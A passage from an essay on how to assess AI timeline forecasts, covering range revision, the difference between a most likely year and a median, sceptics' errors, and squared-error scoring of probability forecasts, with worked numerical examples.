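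Forecasters can also move a date without widening the range around it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident". Three months later they moved their dates sharply. A big surprise usually means that a forecaster understood the process less well than they thought, so the new range should normally be wider than the old one, unless the surprise also settled a major question. Since June, Hassabis has moved his range closer and narrowed it from two years to one. A nearer date can justify a narrower range, but he hasn't explained why his uncertainty has halved.

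Readers often treat a forecast as a prediction of a single year, even when the forecaster gives a range. After many people took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) as a firm prediction, the scenario's website added a note that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, and 45 per cent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030. It would be a mistake to call this forecast a failure if AGI hadn't arrived by 1 January 2028, because the forecast gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance.

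Finally, people often forget that skeptical forecasts can be wrong too. Todd found that expert forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote in October. He had given a 7 per cent chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027.

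A sceptic's doubt can be scored only if it is stated as a probability, which means the sceptic risks a bad score too. One common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If minimal AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, Legg's 65 per cent will score 0.42 and a sceptic's 5 per cent will score almost 0. If it does arrive, Legg will score 0.12 and the sceptic 0.90. On average, the sceptic will score better only if the true chance is below 35 per cent.
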